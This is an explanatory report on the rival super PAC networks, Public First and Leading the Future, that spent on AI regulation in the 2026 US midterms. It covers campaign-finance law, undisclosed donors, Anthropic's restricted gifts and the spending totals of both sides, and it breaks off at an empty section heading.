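# Super PACs that support AI safeguards in the 2026 US midterms

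## Why groups favouring AI safeguards formed super PACs

In the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, voters filled every seat in the House and about a third of the Senate. Two rival political networks spent money on those races to influence the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). Leading the Future, funded by AI investors and executives, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. Public First, which two former members of Congress launched in November 2025, supports candidates of either party who favour binding AI safeguards.

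The founders of Public First built their network in response to Leading the Future, whose organisers had taken their method from the cryptocurrency industry's campaign in the 2024 elections. People who want AI safeguards have since disagreed about how, and how much, to use money in elections. Much of that disagreement depends on what American law allows each kind of political group to do and how much each must disclose about its donors.

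### The legal routes for political money

A super PAC (political action committee) may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it stays independent of the candidates. Two court rulings in 2010 made super PACs possible. In January, the Supreme Court held in *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* that companies and unions may spend their own money urging votes for or against a candidate. In March, a federal appeals court held in *SpeechNow.org v. Federal Election Commission* that the government may not cap contributions to committees that do only this kind of spending. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces the remaining rules, states in *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* that individuals, companies, unions and other political committees may give super PACs unlimited amounts, but foreign nationals, federal contractors and national banks may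 give nothing.

A super PAC can raise unlimited money, but it may not give to a candidate or a party, or discuss certain matters of strategy or timing with the campaign it hopes to help, as the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* explains. It may make independent expenditures, usually on advertising that urges a vote for or against someone, and it must report its donors to the FEC. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave Leading the Future $12.5 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). The network can pass that money to one of its arms, Think Big, which supports Democrats, or American Mission, which supports Republicans, to pay for advertisements in House primaries. The public can trace the money back to Andreessen through FEC filings.

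A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code, is an advocacy nonprofit. It may lobby without limit, and it may also work on election campaigns as long as that is not its primary activity (Chung, 2025, *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*). "Primary" has no precise definition. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) judges each group on its circumstances, including how it spends its money and how its staff and volunteers spend their time. The IRS proposed clearer rules in 2013, which drew a record number of public comments, but it never adopted them. Congress has since barred it from spending money on new rules.

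These nonprofits report their large donors to the IRS, but the public generally does not learn the names. Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) at the centre of the Public First network, can spend a donation on opinion polls or on issue advertisements, which promote a policy or praise or criticise a politician without telling viewers how to vote. It can also give the money to a super PAC. The super PAC must disclose its donors, but it lists Public First Action, not the person who originally gave the money. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* objected to this step because super PACs otherwise have to name the people who fund them. Election spending whose original donors the public cannot see is called dark money.

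The law caps direct donations to a candidate's campaign. *Contribution limits for 2025-2026* (Stoetzer, 2025) gives the limit as $3,500 from one person to one candidate per election. The primary and the general election count separately, so one supporter can give a candidate at most $7,000 across the two. If a software engineer gives $3,500 to a state legislator who is running for Congress, the campaign reports the engineer's name to the FEC and decides how to spend the money.

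A post about AI and campaign finance on the blog Astral Codex Ten observed that candidates prefer direct donations, or "hard money", to outside spending but find them much harder to get. One billionaire can fund a super PAC, while raising $7 million in direct donations takes a thousand people who each give the maximum.

### What the crypto industry did in 2024

Fairshake, a super PAC that supports politicians friendly to cryptocurrency, registered with the FEC in 2023. FactCheck.org's profile, *Fairshake*, lists the exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple Labs and Andreessen Horowitz among the super PAC's largest donors. One affiliate, Defend American Jobs, backed Republicans, and another, Protect Progress, backed Democrats. By late October 2024, Fairshake had raised more than $169 million for that year's congressional races. AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby and until then the most feared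 single-issue group in American elections, raised $87 million that year, according to Astral Codex Ten.

Very few voters choose a member of Congress for their views on cryptocurrency, and Fairshake did not try to change that. Axios' *No crypto talk in the election ads crypto paid for* (2024) reviewed 59 advertisements that Fairshake and its two affiliates ran between 1 September and 24 October, and found that none mentioned cryptocurrency or blockchain, the technology behind it. In Ohio, the Republican affiliate promoted the Senate candidate Bernie Moreno with ads about Social Security. In Michigan, the Democratic affiliate praised Elissa Slotkin for her stance on border security, and in North Carolina, Fairshake paid for ads about rural internet access.

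The industry's spending was aimed at politicians. The blogger danieleth argues in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* that a member of Congress who votes against the industry gains almost nothing with voters, because few of them are paying attention to the issue. The same vote may bring millions of dollars of hostile advertising at the next election, on whatever subject hurts that member most. A vote for the industry loses the member little support and may bring millions in help. As a former Coinbase employee told the New Yorker writer Charles Duhigg, "It's about hitting politicians where they are most sensitive—reelection" (quoted in Axios' *Silicon Valley's political muscles*, 2024).

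The standard example became Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman from California who ran for the Senate in 2024. Fairshake spent about $10 million against her in the primary, where she came third. The attack ads were not about crypto; Astral Codex Ten recalled an accusation that she had mistreated her staff. Astral Codex Ten calls her a critic of cryptocurrency, but *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?* (Mueller, 2025) reports that she had taken no real position on it and was surprised by the attack. According to FactCheck.org, Fairshake reportedly opposed her because it expected her to side with Senator Elizabeth Warren, a critic of crypto. If Mueller is right, the warning to other politicians was harsher than most accounts suggest, because keeping quiet had not protected Porter.

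The largest single effort was in Ohio, where Defend American Jobs spent $40.13 million to help Moreno defeat Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Tim Scott, the Republican who succeeded Brown as chairman, later said that the industry had "literally" put Moreno in the Senate.

It is much less clear how many races Fairshake decided. Porter might have lost even without Fairshake's spending against her. Mueller found that AIPAC, its employees or its super PAC had also put money into 61 of the 65 races where Fairshake's committees spent. Some overlap was inevitable, since AIPAC endorsed 361 candidates. But two people who knew Fairshake's internal discussions told Mueller that it had often followed AIPAC's lead, and one of them said the aim was largely to get headlines from likely wins. A Fairshake spokesman rejected this.

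Fairshake could deter politicians as long as they believed it could defeat them. One crypto advocate told Mueller that the industry had wanted to build up a "mystique", a sense that opposing it would end a politician's career. In 2025 Congress passed a law on stablecoins, digital tokens that stand in for dollars, and several members whom Fairshake had helped to elect sat on the committees that drafted it. That doesn't prove that the spending secured the law, but it was enough to make the method look worth copying.

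### Leading the Future and the national rulebook

Leading the Future launched on 25 August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. The launch statement, which appears in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), lists its supporters as Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity. Meta, the owner of Facebook, did not join but set up its own super PACs for state politics.

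Leading the Future resembled Fairshake by design. Andreessen Horowitz funded both, and Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, had been Fairshake's spokesman. Vlasto had earlier worked for two New York Democrats, Senator Chuck Schumer and Governor Andrew Cuomo. The other leader, Zac Moffatt, runs Targeted Victory, a consulting firm that serves Republicans. They planned to use federal and state super PACs to spend in primaries and general elections, and 501(c)(4)s to draft policy and publish scorecards on legislators. Fortune (2025) reported that the group also aimed to counter the case for regulation made by prominent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

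Leading the Future began in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. Congress had passed no general law on AI, so state legislatures were writing the rules. The network's main policy aim was preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. On 24 November 2025 it started a $10 million campaign for a national AI policy of this kind (Newsio, *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy*, 2025). Nathan Leamer, who ran its advocacy arm, Build American AI, said that the public wanted "a uniform national approach to AI". The industry argues that companies should not have to follow different rules in different states. Supporters of state laws reply that a weak federal law would remove the only existing safeguards and put little in their place.

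Two state laws matter most here because the legislators who wrote them ran for Congress in 2026. New York's RAISE Act, written by state legislator Alex Bores, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers of the most advanced AI to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours ("New York RAISE Act", The Paypers, November 2026). California's SB 53, written by state senator Scott Wiener, has been in force since January 2026. It also requires published frameworks, along with whistleblower protection and incident reports within 15 days.

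Leading the Future does not oppose every such law. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York persuaded legislators to weaken the RAISE Act's reporting requirements and reduce its penalties before she signed it, which brought it closer to California's law. Leading the Future then supported the final version, according to a news article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. It continued to oppose one of the lawmakers who had backed the stronger bill. Politicians could conclude that backing a stronger bill may draw the network's opposition even if it supports the final law.

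### The founding of Public First

When Leading the Future appeared, advocates of AI safeguards had nothing comparable. An Astral Codex Ten post traced the gap partly to the 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In the early 2020s, people connected with FTX had led the political work of effective altruism, a movement whose members give away part of their income and many of whom worry about AI. That work ended with the company's collapse, and few people wanted to be seen trying again. The post urged readers to organise, arguing that American political spending is small enough for a committed group to make a difference.

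Public First went public on 25 November 2025, the day after Leading the Future began its campaign for preemption. Public First's founders said they would raise at least $50 million; danieleth, relying on a New York Times report, puts the planned spending at $50 million to $100 million. The lower figure was about half of what the industry's network had promised at its launch.

When the network launched, Brad Carson, a Democrat who had represented Oklahoma in the House, was president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group that lobbies for AI rules. Chris Stewart, a Republican and Air Force veteran, had represented Utah for more than a decade. Six weeks before the launch, he became chair of a new AI team at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. In the institute's *AFPI Launches Artificial Intelligence Team* (2025), Stewart said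 the team took inspiration from the administration's AI Action Plan. Each founder therefore already had a policy job and standing in his own party, which was useful for a network that meant to work in both parties.

The organisation follows Fairshake's layout, with a central nonprofit, the 501(c)(4) Public First Action, that does public education and policy work. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* lists three super PACs tied to it: Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats, Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans, and Public First, which can support either. Carson leads the Democratic arm and Stewart the Republican one, according to Citation Needed, a project that tracks political money from the technology industry. The founders presumably split the arms by party for the same reason the crypto and AI industries did. Republican primary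 voters have little reason to trust an advertisement from a group that also supports Democrats.

Carson has described the purpose as a promise to politicians that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards". This reverses Fairshake's strategy of deterring politicians from opposing an industry. Leading the Future could frighten legislators only if opposing the industry carried serious political risk and brought no help, and Public First offered the help. danieleth went further and argued that a counterweight need not match the industry's spending. With large donors on both sides, a politician may as well do what voters want, and polls showed that voters wanted more regulation. Crypto's opponents lacked this advantage in 2024 because most voters had no strong opinion about crypto.

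Public First's first planned campaigns were in support of two Republican senators. Urwin reported in *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* that the group intended to run television ads thanking Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee for her work on technology policy, and a campaign on behalf of Pete Ricketts of Nebraska.

Anthropic (2026), the AI company that gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026, summarised the policies that the group works for:

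- transparency rules that let the public see how the companies building the most powerful AI models manage risk
- a strong federal framework for AI, and no preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards
- export controls on AI chips, to keep the United States ahead of authoritarian rivals
- targeted regulation of the nearest serious dangers, which it names as biological weapons and cyberattacks that AI makes easier

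The two networks are closer on preemption than their advertising might suggest. Carson has said that if Washington produces a "comprehensive federal approach to these problems", preemption is a natural part of the constitutional order. Both sides could therefore accept a national law that overrides state laws, but they disagree about how much it must require of AI companies to justify doing so.

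## Who funds Public First, and the dispute over undisclosed donors

At the end of June 2026, the nonprofit Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, $20 million of it in the previous ten days. According to Axios, Anthropic had given only its original $20 million by then. The company gave another $20 million in July. Public First Action has not named its other donors. Anthropic gave on the condition that its money not be spent on election campaigns, so unnamed donors must have paid for most of the campaign advertising the network ran in 2026.

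### From the donor to the advertisement

On 4 May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million of his own money to the network's bipartisan super PAC, which is also called Public First. Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the FEC, lists the date, the amount and Amodei's employer. It also shows that four Anthropic employees and one Google DeepMind employee gave the super PAC a combined $2.4 million from 8 to 11 June. On 12 June the super PAC sent $2 million to Jobs and Democracy, the network's Democratic arm. Over the whole quarter, the super PAC took in $3.41 million and passed on $3.3 million.

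The Public First super PAC bought no campaign advertising itself, but Jobs and Democracy did. *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026), a page in Transformer's campaign finance tracker, shows that about $15 million of its $18.5 million in independent expenditures supported Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act. It is therefore possible to connect Amodei and his colleagues to the advertising for Bores, but not to match a particular dollar to a particular advertisement. Public First filed its report on 15 July, three weeks after the New York primary, so voters learned about Amodei's gift too late to take it into account.

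If Amodei had given the money to Public First Action instead, the super PACs' filings would have named only the nonprofit, though they would still have shown how the money was spent. For example, Jobs and Democracy PAC's *Schedule E* (2026), a spending report from April, lists $18,000 for producing an advertisement and $57,720 for placing it online, both paid to the firm Bryson Gillette in support of Brian Poindexter, a Democrat running for the House in Ohio. The public can see these details but can't learn who gave the money.

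Even the disclosed records need to be read with care. In Jobs and Democracy PAC's *Response to Request for Additional Information* (2026), the committee's treasurer answered an FEC query about late spending reports and said it had tightened its procedures. The treasurer also said that Bryson Gillette had fully refunded one payment for a digital ad buy, but that the payment still appeared in the committee's quarterly report because of how the FEC's software handles corrections. The letter did not name the candidate, so it is unclear whether the refund concerns Poindexter.

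### Anthropic's gifts and their restriction

Anthropic announced its first $20 million for Public First Action on 12 February 2026, writing that the group would "support public education about AI, promote safeguards" and help keep America ahead in AI. The company also complained that "vast resources" had gone to political organisations on the other side. The announcement did not mention any limit on how the group could use the money.

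Journalists interpreted Anthropic's $20 million donation as campaign money. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) reported that the company would spend the money to back candidates who support regulation. Bloomberg Government's headline, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), described the donation the same way. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action publicly corrected them.

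Two months later, an Anthropic spokesperson told a reporter that the company had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections". *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*, the Transformer article that broke the news, concluded that Public First might be "less a competitive counterweight than a paper tiger". It also argued that the misunderstanding had probably helped Public First. While people believed that a fast-growing AI company was paying for the network's campaigns, and might pay many millions more, the network looked like a match for Leading the Future. That could attract other donors and reassure politicians who were considering supporting regulation. Fairshake had relied on a similar effect in 2024.

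The restriction still allows polling, lobbying and issue advertisements, and some of these advertisements come very close to campaigning. Transformer described one that said "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked viewers to call him and tell him to "stand strong for AI safeguards". Because it did not tell anyone how to vote, it does not necessarily count as political activity under the tax rules. In July 2026, Public First Action also began a $15 million project to win Republicans and conservatives over to AI safeguards, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Such work could fit Anthropic's condition, though the public cannot see which donor's money pays for which project.

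Anthropic (2026) announced its second $20 million on 21 July, and this time it stated from the outset that neither gift may be used to influence the election of any candidate "for federal, state, or local ...". The April statement had mentioned only federal elections. Anthropic said it was giving more because AI had become more capable, and Axios (2026) noted that the company cited its own Mythos model as one of the reasons. An early version of Mythos had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.

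The condition applies only to Anthropic's money, however. If Public First Action was going to spend $10 million on polling anyway and Anthropic pays for it, $10 million from other donors becomes available for super PACs.

Tax law makes this effect larger. People usually take the limit on a 501(c)(4)'s election work to be just under half of its spending. Suppose that other donors give Public First Action $40 million. Without Anthropic's money, the nonprofit could spend just under $20 million of that on elections and would have to spend the rest on other work. If Anthropic's $40 million pays for the other work, nearly all of the other donors' money can go to super PACs. Anthropic's gifts can therefore increase the network's election spending considerably even if none of that money reaches a super PAC. This would comply with the condition, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic or Public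 First Action planned it. But the restriction would separate Anthropic from the network's campaigns less completely than it first appears to.

### The ban on contributions by federal contractors

Anthropic revealed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether its gift complied with the law on government contractors. The law bars contractors from contributing to super PACs and to candidates and parties in federal elections, and is meant to stop companies from using political donations to win government business.

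Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), from a lawsuit it filed in March, describes extensive work with the federal government, particularly the Department of War. According to the complaint, Claude was the only frontier AI model on the department's classified systems. A $20 million contribution from Anthropic to Jobs and Democracy would therefore have violated the ban.

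A contractor may still give to a nonprofit for education or lobbying. But if that nonprofit also funds super PACs, the contractor's money could reach an election under the nonprofit's name. The Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole* described this route and found that the FEC seldom punishes even clear violations. The commission fined one contractor, the Hamilton Company, $56,000 over a $300,000 donation to a super PAC in the 2020 election cycle. Craig Holman of the watchdog group Public Citizen told the newspaper that he had filed many complaints about indirect contributions by contractors and that none had led to enforcement.

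The obvious way for a contractor to comply with this law is to require in writing that its money not be used in federal elections. Anthropic may have imposed its condition for that reason, although it has not said so. Its July statement goes further than the law requires, because the ban does not apply to state and local races.

The ban also allows a company's executives and staff to give their own money. Public First could spend Amodei's $1 million donation on campaigns for or against politicians, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). In April Anthropic set up AnthroPAC, a conventional political committee that gives to candidates of both parties. Employees fund it through voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 a year each, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates*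 (2026).

Leading the Future, the industry's network, has faced a similar question about a donation. Perplexity is a government contractor, and a legally separate entity called Perplex AI gave the network $100,000, according to Transformer.

### Who paid for the super PACs

Once Anthropic had disclosed the restriction, it was unclear who was paying for Public First's campaigns. By mid-April the three super PACs had reported $3.48 million in election spending, but their filings showed only one contribution from the nonprofit, for $50,000. Carson told the New York Times in February that his group had raised nearly $50 million. A spokesman did not tell Transformer whether the nonprofit or the super PACs had raised the money, or how much could be spent on elections.

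New quarterly filings came out a few days later, and Transformer worked out part of the answer from them:

- Public First Action had given the super PACs at least $5.5 million.
- Money that goes to a super PAC is for influencing elections.
- Anthropic, the nonprofit's only publicly known donor, had barred that use of its $20 million.
- Other donors must therefore have supplied the $5.5 million, and nobody outside the organisation knew who they were.

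Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page in the technology writer Molly White's tracker, shows that the nonprofit sent $50,000 on 24 December 2025 and $5.5 million between 17 and 24 February 2026. The larger transfers began five days after Anthropic announced its gift. This timing could mean that Anthropic's money had freed other donations for election work, but it could equally reflect the 3 March primaries in Texas and North Carolina, where the super PACs were backing candidates.

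Transformer's reasoning holds only if Public First Action kept to Anthropic's condition, and outsiders cannot check whether it did. The total also doesn't show whether the $5.5 million came from one person or several hundred.

By the end of September, the same calculation gave a much bigger number. The table combines the donor lists from the tracker's page on Jobs and Democracy with those in Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) and *Public First* (2026).

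| Super PAC | From Public First Action | From the Public First super PAC | From named individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy | $15.40 million | $4.05 million | $0.24 million |
| Defending Our Values | $7.94 million | $0.30 million | $0.16 million |
| Public First | $1.00 million | – | $3.91 million |
| Total | $24.34 million | $4.35 million | $4.31 million |

The three super PACs took in about $29.7 million, excluding the third column, which would double-count money moved from one super PAC to another. Public First Action supplied about 82 percent of that total, and named individuals about 15 percent. If the nonprofit followed Anthropic's condition, donors the public cannot identify provided at least $24.3 million, more than four times the April figure.

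The $24.3 million is a minimum, because donations made after 30 September would appear in later filings, including the post-election reports due on 3 December. The true figure is probably not much higher. Super PACs have to report independent expenditures within a day or two, and by 1 December the network had reported $26.4 million of them. It had already raised more than that by the end of September, which suggests that it did not need much new money in the last weeks of the campaign.

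Other donors who were willing to pay for election work gave Public First more than Anthropic's entire first donation. These figures also counter Transformer's suspicion that the network might be weaker than it appeared.

The named donors are mostly people who build or study AI. These are the largest, with their gifts to all three super PACs added together:

| Donor | Employer listed in the filings | Total |
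|---|---|---|
| Peter Lofgren | Anthropic | $1,004,900 |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | $1,000,000 |
| Jan Leike | Anthropic | $600,000 |
| Michael Cohen | University of California | $500,000 |
| Shauna Kravec | Anthropic | $500,000 |
| Nicholas Joseph | Anthropic | $250,000 |
| Kate Woolverton | Google DeepMind | $250,000 |
| Todor Markov | Meta Superintelligence Labs | $100,000 |

Leike leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Cohen researches AI policy at Berkeley. Including a $5,000 gift from another researcher, Anthropic employees gave about $3.36 million, more than three-quarters of the money from named individuals.

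The available figures do not support Citation Needed's description of the network as "funded chiefly" by Anthropic. In June, Anthropic's $20 million was at most a quarter of what Public First Action said it had raised. Its second gift would have brought its share to about 40 percent if nobody else had given in the meantime. Anthropic's staff provided around 11 percent of the super PACs' money, and the company itself should have provided none. Anthropic is still the largest known donor by a wide margin. Some of the unnamed donors may also work for the company or own shares in it, in which case Anthropic and people connected to it would account for more of the money than these figures show.

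### Whether a group that asks for transparency should name its donors

Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top policy issue and wants AI companies to disclose how they manage risks, but it does not disclose who funds its own campaigns. Transformer called this ironic. It also noted that most of the super PACs' named donors come from effective altruism and the San Francisco Bay Area's AI safety community, where people highly value openness and frank argument. In April, Public First Action was the only AI-related nonprofit of its kind passing money to super PACs.

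Public First Action declined to comment on its donors, as is its general policy. Its spokesman said the group was speaking up for the public "in an election that anti-regulatory voices are trying to buy". Cohen, then the largest named individual donor, told Transformer that funding super PACs through a nonprofit "seems pretty standard". Cohen is right that groups across American politics do this, and Transformer expected a nonprofit led by Taylor Budowich, a former aide to Donald Trump, to set up its own super PAC. But being common doesn't make the arrangement a good fit for a group that campaigns for openness.

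A better defence, which Transformer partly made on the group's behalf, is that transparency about AI models lets outsiders judge whether a dangerous technology is safe, while transparency about donations helps to prevent corruption. A person can want the first without having strong views on the second. This answers the charge of hypocrisy fairly well, but voters who see an advertisement for a congressional candidate still have a reason to want to know who paid for it, whatever its sponsors think about AI.

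Donors can have good reasons to stay anonymous. An AI company employee, for example, might not want to be seen funding a campaign against the company's interests. Several such employees still gave openly, including Woolverton at Google DeepMind, Markov at Meta, and Dillon Bowen at OpenAI, who gave $5,000. OpenAI's president is one of Leading the Future's main donors. Public First Action has not publicly said that its other donors need this kind of protection.

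Voters can trace an election advertisement from Leading the Future's network to the people who funded it, but usually cannot do so for one from Public First's. Leading the Future's super PACs disclose their donors. It also has an opaque nonprofit, Build American AI, but that nonprofit receives money from Leading the Future's super PAC, whereas Public First Action gives money to super PACs.

Build American AI almost certainly has further donors whom it does not name, and it has been secretive in other ways. In May 2026 WIRED published an investigation by Taylor Lorenz into its use of social media. Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, summarised the findings in a press release, *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026). Build American AI had used outside vendors to reach left-of-centre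 influencers on TikTok and Instagram, who carried its message in unlabelled advertisements. Viewers did not know that they were watching political advertising or who had paid for it.

Leading the Future's super PACs have also faced a formal complaint about secrecy, over the companies they pay. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, announced in *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) that it had asked the FEC to act against Think Big and American Mission. Each had sent more than 90 percent of its spending, over $10 million in total, to two Delaware corporations. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) adds that both corporations registered on the same day and gave mail centres as their official locations. The Campaign Legal Center alleges that they are shells that hide which firms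 make the advertisements and contact voters. If it is right, Leading the Future is concealing where its money goes, whereas Public First conceals its donors.

The source of a super PAC's money matters more to voters than which firms it pays, because a donor may expect something from a politician and an advertising firm generally does not. Greg Brockman's gifts show the limits of disclosure, though. Brockman and his wife gave in a personal capacity, and OpenAI maintains that it is staying out of the midterms. The filings list Brockman's name and position, but readers still have to guess whether the company's wishes played any part.

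Public First usually complains that its rival, Leading the Future, claims to want a federal standard while privately working against regulation. As Transformer observed, an accusation of bad faith is less persuasive from a group that keeps its own affairs private. Public First Action could fix this without any change in the law by asking donors who want to fund election work to give directly to the super PACs, as Cohen and Amodei did, and keeping the nonprofit's money for education and lobbying.

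### Whether Anthropic is buying rules that suit it

White's tracker also reports the criticism that Anthropic is "simply pushing policies that would benefit its business". Some critics see no important difference between the two networks. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts Anthropic with OpenAI, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz in "Big AI", a small group that has given more than $180 million to political organisations to elect candidates who will advance its preferred policies. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) also treats both networks as part of the AI lobby, but notes Anthropic's condition.

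The condition makes the Campaign Legal Center's description inaccurate for Anthropic's corporate gifts, at least on paper. But the watchdog's main worry is that a few rich companies and people drown out everyone else in the debate over their own regulation, and they can do that with issue ads as well as with campaign ads.

Safety rules could help Anthropic. They might cost its competitors more, since Anthropic already has staff and procedures for safety testing. A large compliance burden might keep new companies out of the market. Anthropic also sells itself as the careful AI company, and people who worry about AI may prefer to buy from it.

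Anthropic denied the charge when it made its first gift, writing that "Effective AI governance means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less." It also said transparency rules should cover only the developers of the most powerful models, to avoid holding back smaller companies. This exemption counts in Anthropic's favour, because a company that wanted to drive out start-ups would not ask for it, but the exemption would not help rivals of Anthropic's own size.

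Of the individual policies, restrictions on selling advanced chips to China are the weakest evidence of Anthropic's motives. Anthropic supports them on grounds of national security, but they would also hold back Chinese companies that compete with it. The same goes for its July call for action against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company that cared only about security and a company that cared only about profit would both take these positions.

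Transparency rules are not much better evidence, because Anthropic already publishes a good deal about how it manages risk, so a law requiring publication would require it to change little.

Anthropic's more recent proposals could seriously hurt its own business. In July it wrote that transparency alone was no longer enough and called for mandatory testing, independent evaluation, civil penalties and, ultimately, a way for governments to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Anthropic makes some of the most powerful models in the world, and it had judged one of them too dangerous for general release. A government with the power to block models might well block one of Anthropic's first. These proposals are the best evidence so far that the company is acting on principle, but a strict rule is easier to propose than to accept, and nobody yet knows how Anthropic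 would behave if Congress were about to pass such a law.

Anthropic's response to the details of a bill would be a harder test. Suppose legislators drafted a rule that would delay Anthropic's next model but not affect its competitors. If the company supported the rule, or at least did not lobby to weaken it, business interest would be a poor explanation. If it backed strict rules in public and then worked to soften the clauses that affected it most, White's critics would have a strong case.

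Public First Action's published aims have so far been nearly the same as Anthropic's. This could mean that Anthropic, as a donor, sets the group's agenda, or just that it found a group it already agreed with. Their behaviour would help distinguish these explanations only if they disagreed. If Public First Action campaigned for a bill that Anthropic opposed, for example, that would be good evidence of its independence.

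The named donors already offer a little evidence. Cohen works at a university, and Woolverton, Markov and Bowen work for Anthropic's competitors. The four gave $855,000 in total, and none has an obvious business reason to help Anthropic. Anthropic's employees gave almost four times as much. They may be sincere, since many people join the company because they worry about AI, but they also gain when the company does well. It is impossible to tell from their donations which motive mattered more.

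The strength of the charge of company interest depends mostly on who gave the other $24.3 million. The charge would be much more convincing if those donors were mainly investors in Anthropic, and would have little support if they were philanthropists with no stake in any AI company. Public First Action knows which is closer to the truth, but it has given up the most direct way to rebut its critics by keeping the donors' names private.

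## How much each side raised and spent

Leading the Future spent about $37.6 million on congressional candidates in this election cycle, and the Public First network spent about $26.4 million. A widely used count taken three days after the election instead shows the safety side ahead, with $44.4 million to the industry's $27.9 million. That count includes several other groups with Public First and appears to miss about $10 million of the industry's spending.

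### The totals at four dates

The spending columns below include only independent expenditures. The two "raised" columns are not directly comparable, because one comes from FEC filings and the other from Public First's own statements.

| | Leading the Future: received by its super PACs | Leading the Future: independent expenditures | Public First: raised, by its own account | Public First: independent expenditures |
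|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | $75.5 million | $8.2 million | more than $50 million | $3.6 million |
| End of June | $75.8 million | $24.7 million | more than $80 million | $20.8 million |
| Late October | about $76 million | about $35 million | more than $100 million | $23.3 million |
| After the election | about $76 million | $37.6 million | more than $100 million | $26.4 million |

The April spending figures come from an early version of Transformer's (2026) campaign finance tracker, with data up to 10 April. The spending figures for the end of June come from Citation Needed's *Networks*, a page in Molly White's tracker, and the industry's final figure comes from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. The late October figure for Leading the Future is an estimate, calculated as the final total minus roughly $2.6 million for the last week of the campaign. Public First's "more than $100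 million" is the $80 million it announced in June plus Anthropic's second gift in July.

Most of the apparent $3 million rise in Public First's spending after late October comes from a difference between sources. The October figure is from Citation Needed and the final one is from Transformer, and their figures for the network's June spending on Alex Bores differ by $1.8 million. It isn't clear which is right. The main new spending was about $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman from Colorado.

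### Pledges, receipts and cash

In April, Leading the Future said it and its affiliated groups had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Transformer's *Leading the Future* (2026) shows that the main super PAC had received $75.5 million by the end of March. The other $65 million or so could be gifts to the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, money for state committees, or unpaid pledges.

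Some evidence suggests that the network counted pledges as money raised. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). In the next three months, its main super PAC received another $25 million, all from Andreessen Horowitz's founders. If the $125 million had included only money already received, the April total should have been at least $150 million. The April figure of "more than $140 million" makes more sense if the earlier figure already included some of the founders' new money.

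The super PACs' receipts hardly grew after that. Citation Needed now gives a total of $80.8 million, but the donors it lists gave only about $75.9 million. The extra $5 million may come from the tracker double-counting a transfer from Leading the Future to Think Big, its Democratic arm.

Public First's own fundraising claims are harder to check. Its three super PACs had taken in $29.7 million by the end of September, about two-fifths of what Leading the Future's super PACs had received. Leading the Future was also well ahead in April, according to the two networks' own figures. CNBC said in July that the two groups had raised more than $200 million together. That total is based on the groups' own claims, roughly Leading the Future's $125 million plus Public First's $80 million, and filings confirm much less.

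The cash on hand reported in FEC filings can also mislead. At the end of March, Leading the Future's main super PAC had $51 million, while Public First's three super PACs had about $2.8 million between them. Those filings did not include the money held by Public First Action. It said it had more than $50 million, and it could pass much of that on to the super PACs, though not Anthropic's restricted $20 million.

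The industry also kept some money outside its federal super PACs. According to NOTUS, it reported $70 million in cash at the end of 2025, of which the three super PACs then in the network held just under $50 million.

### Why the published totals disagree

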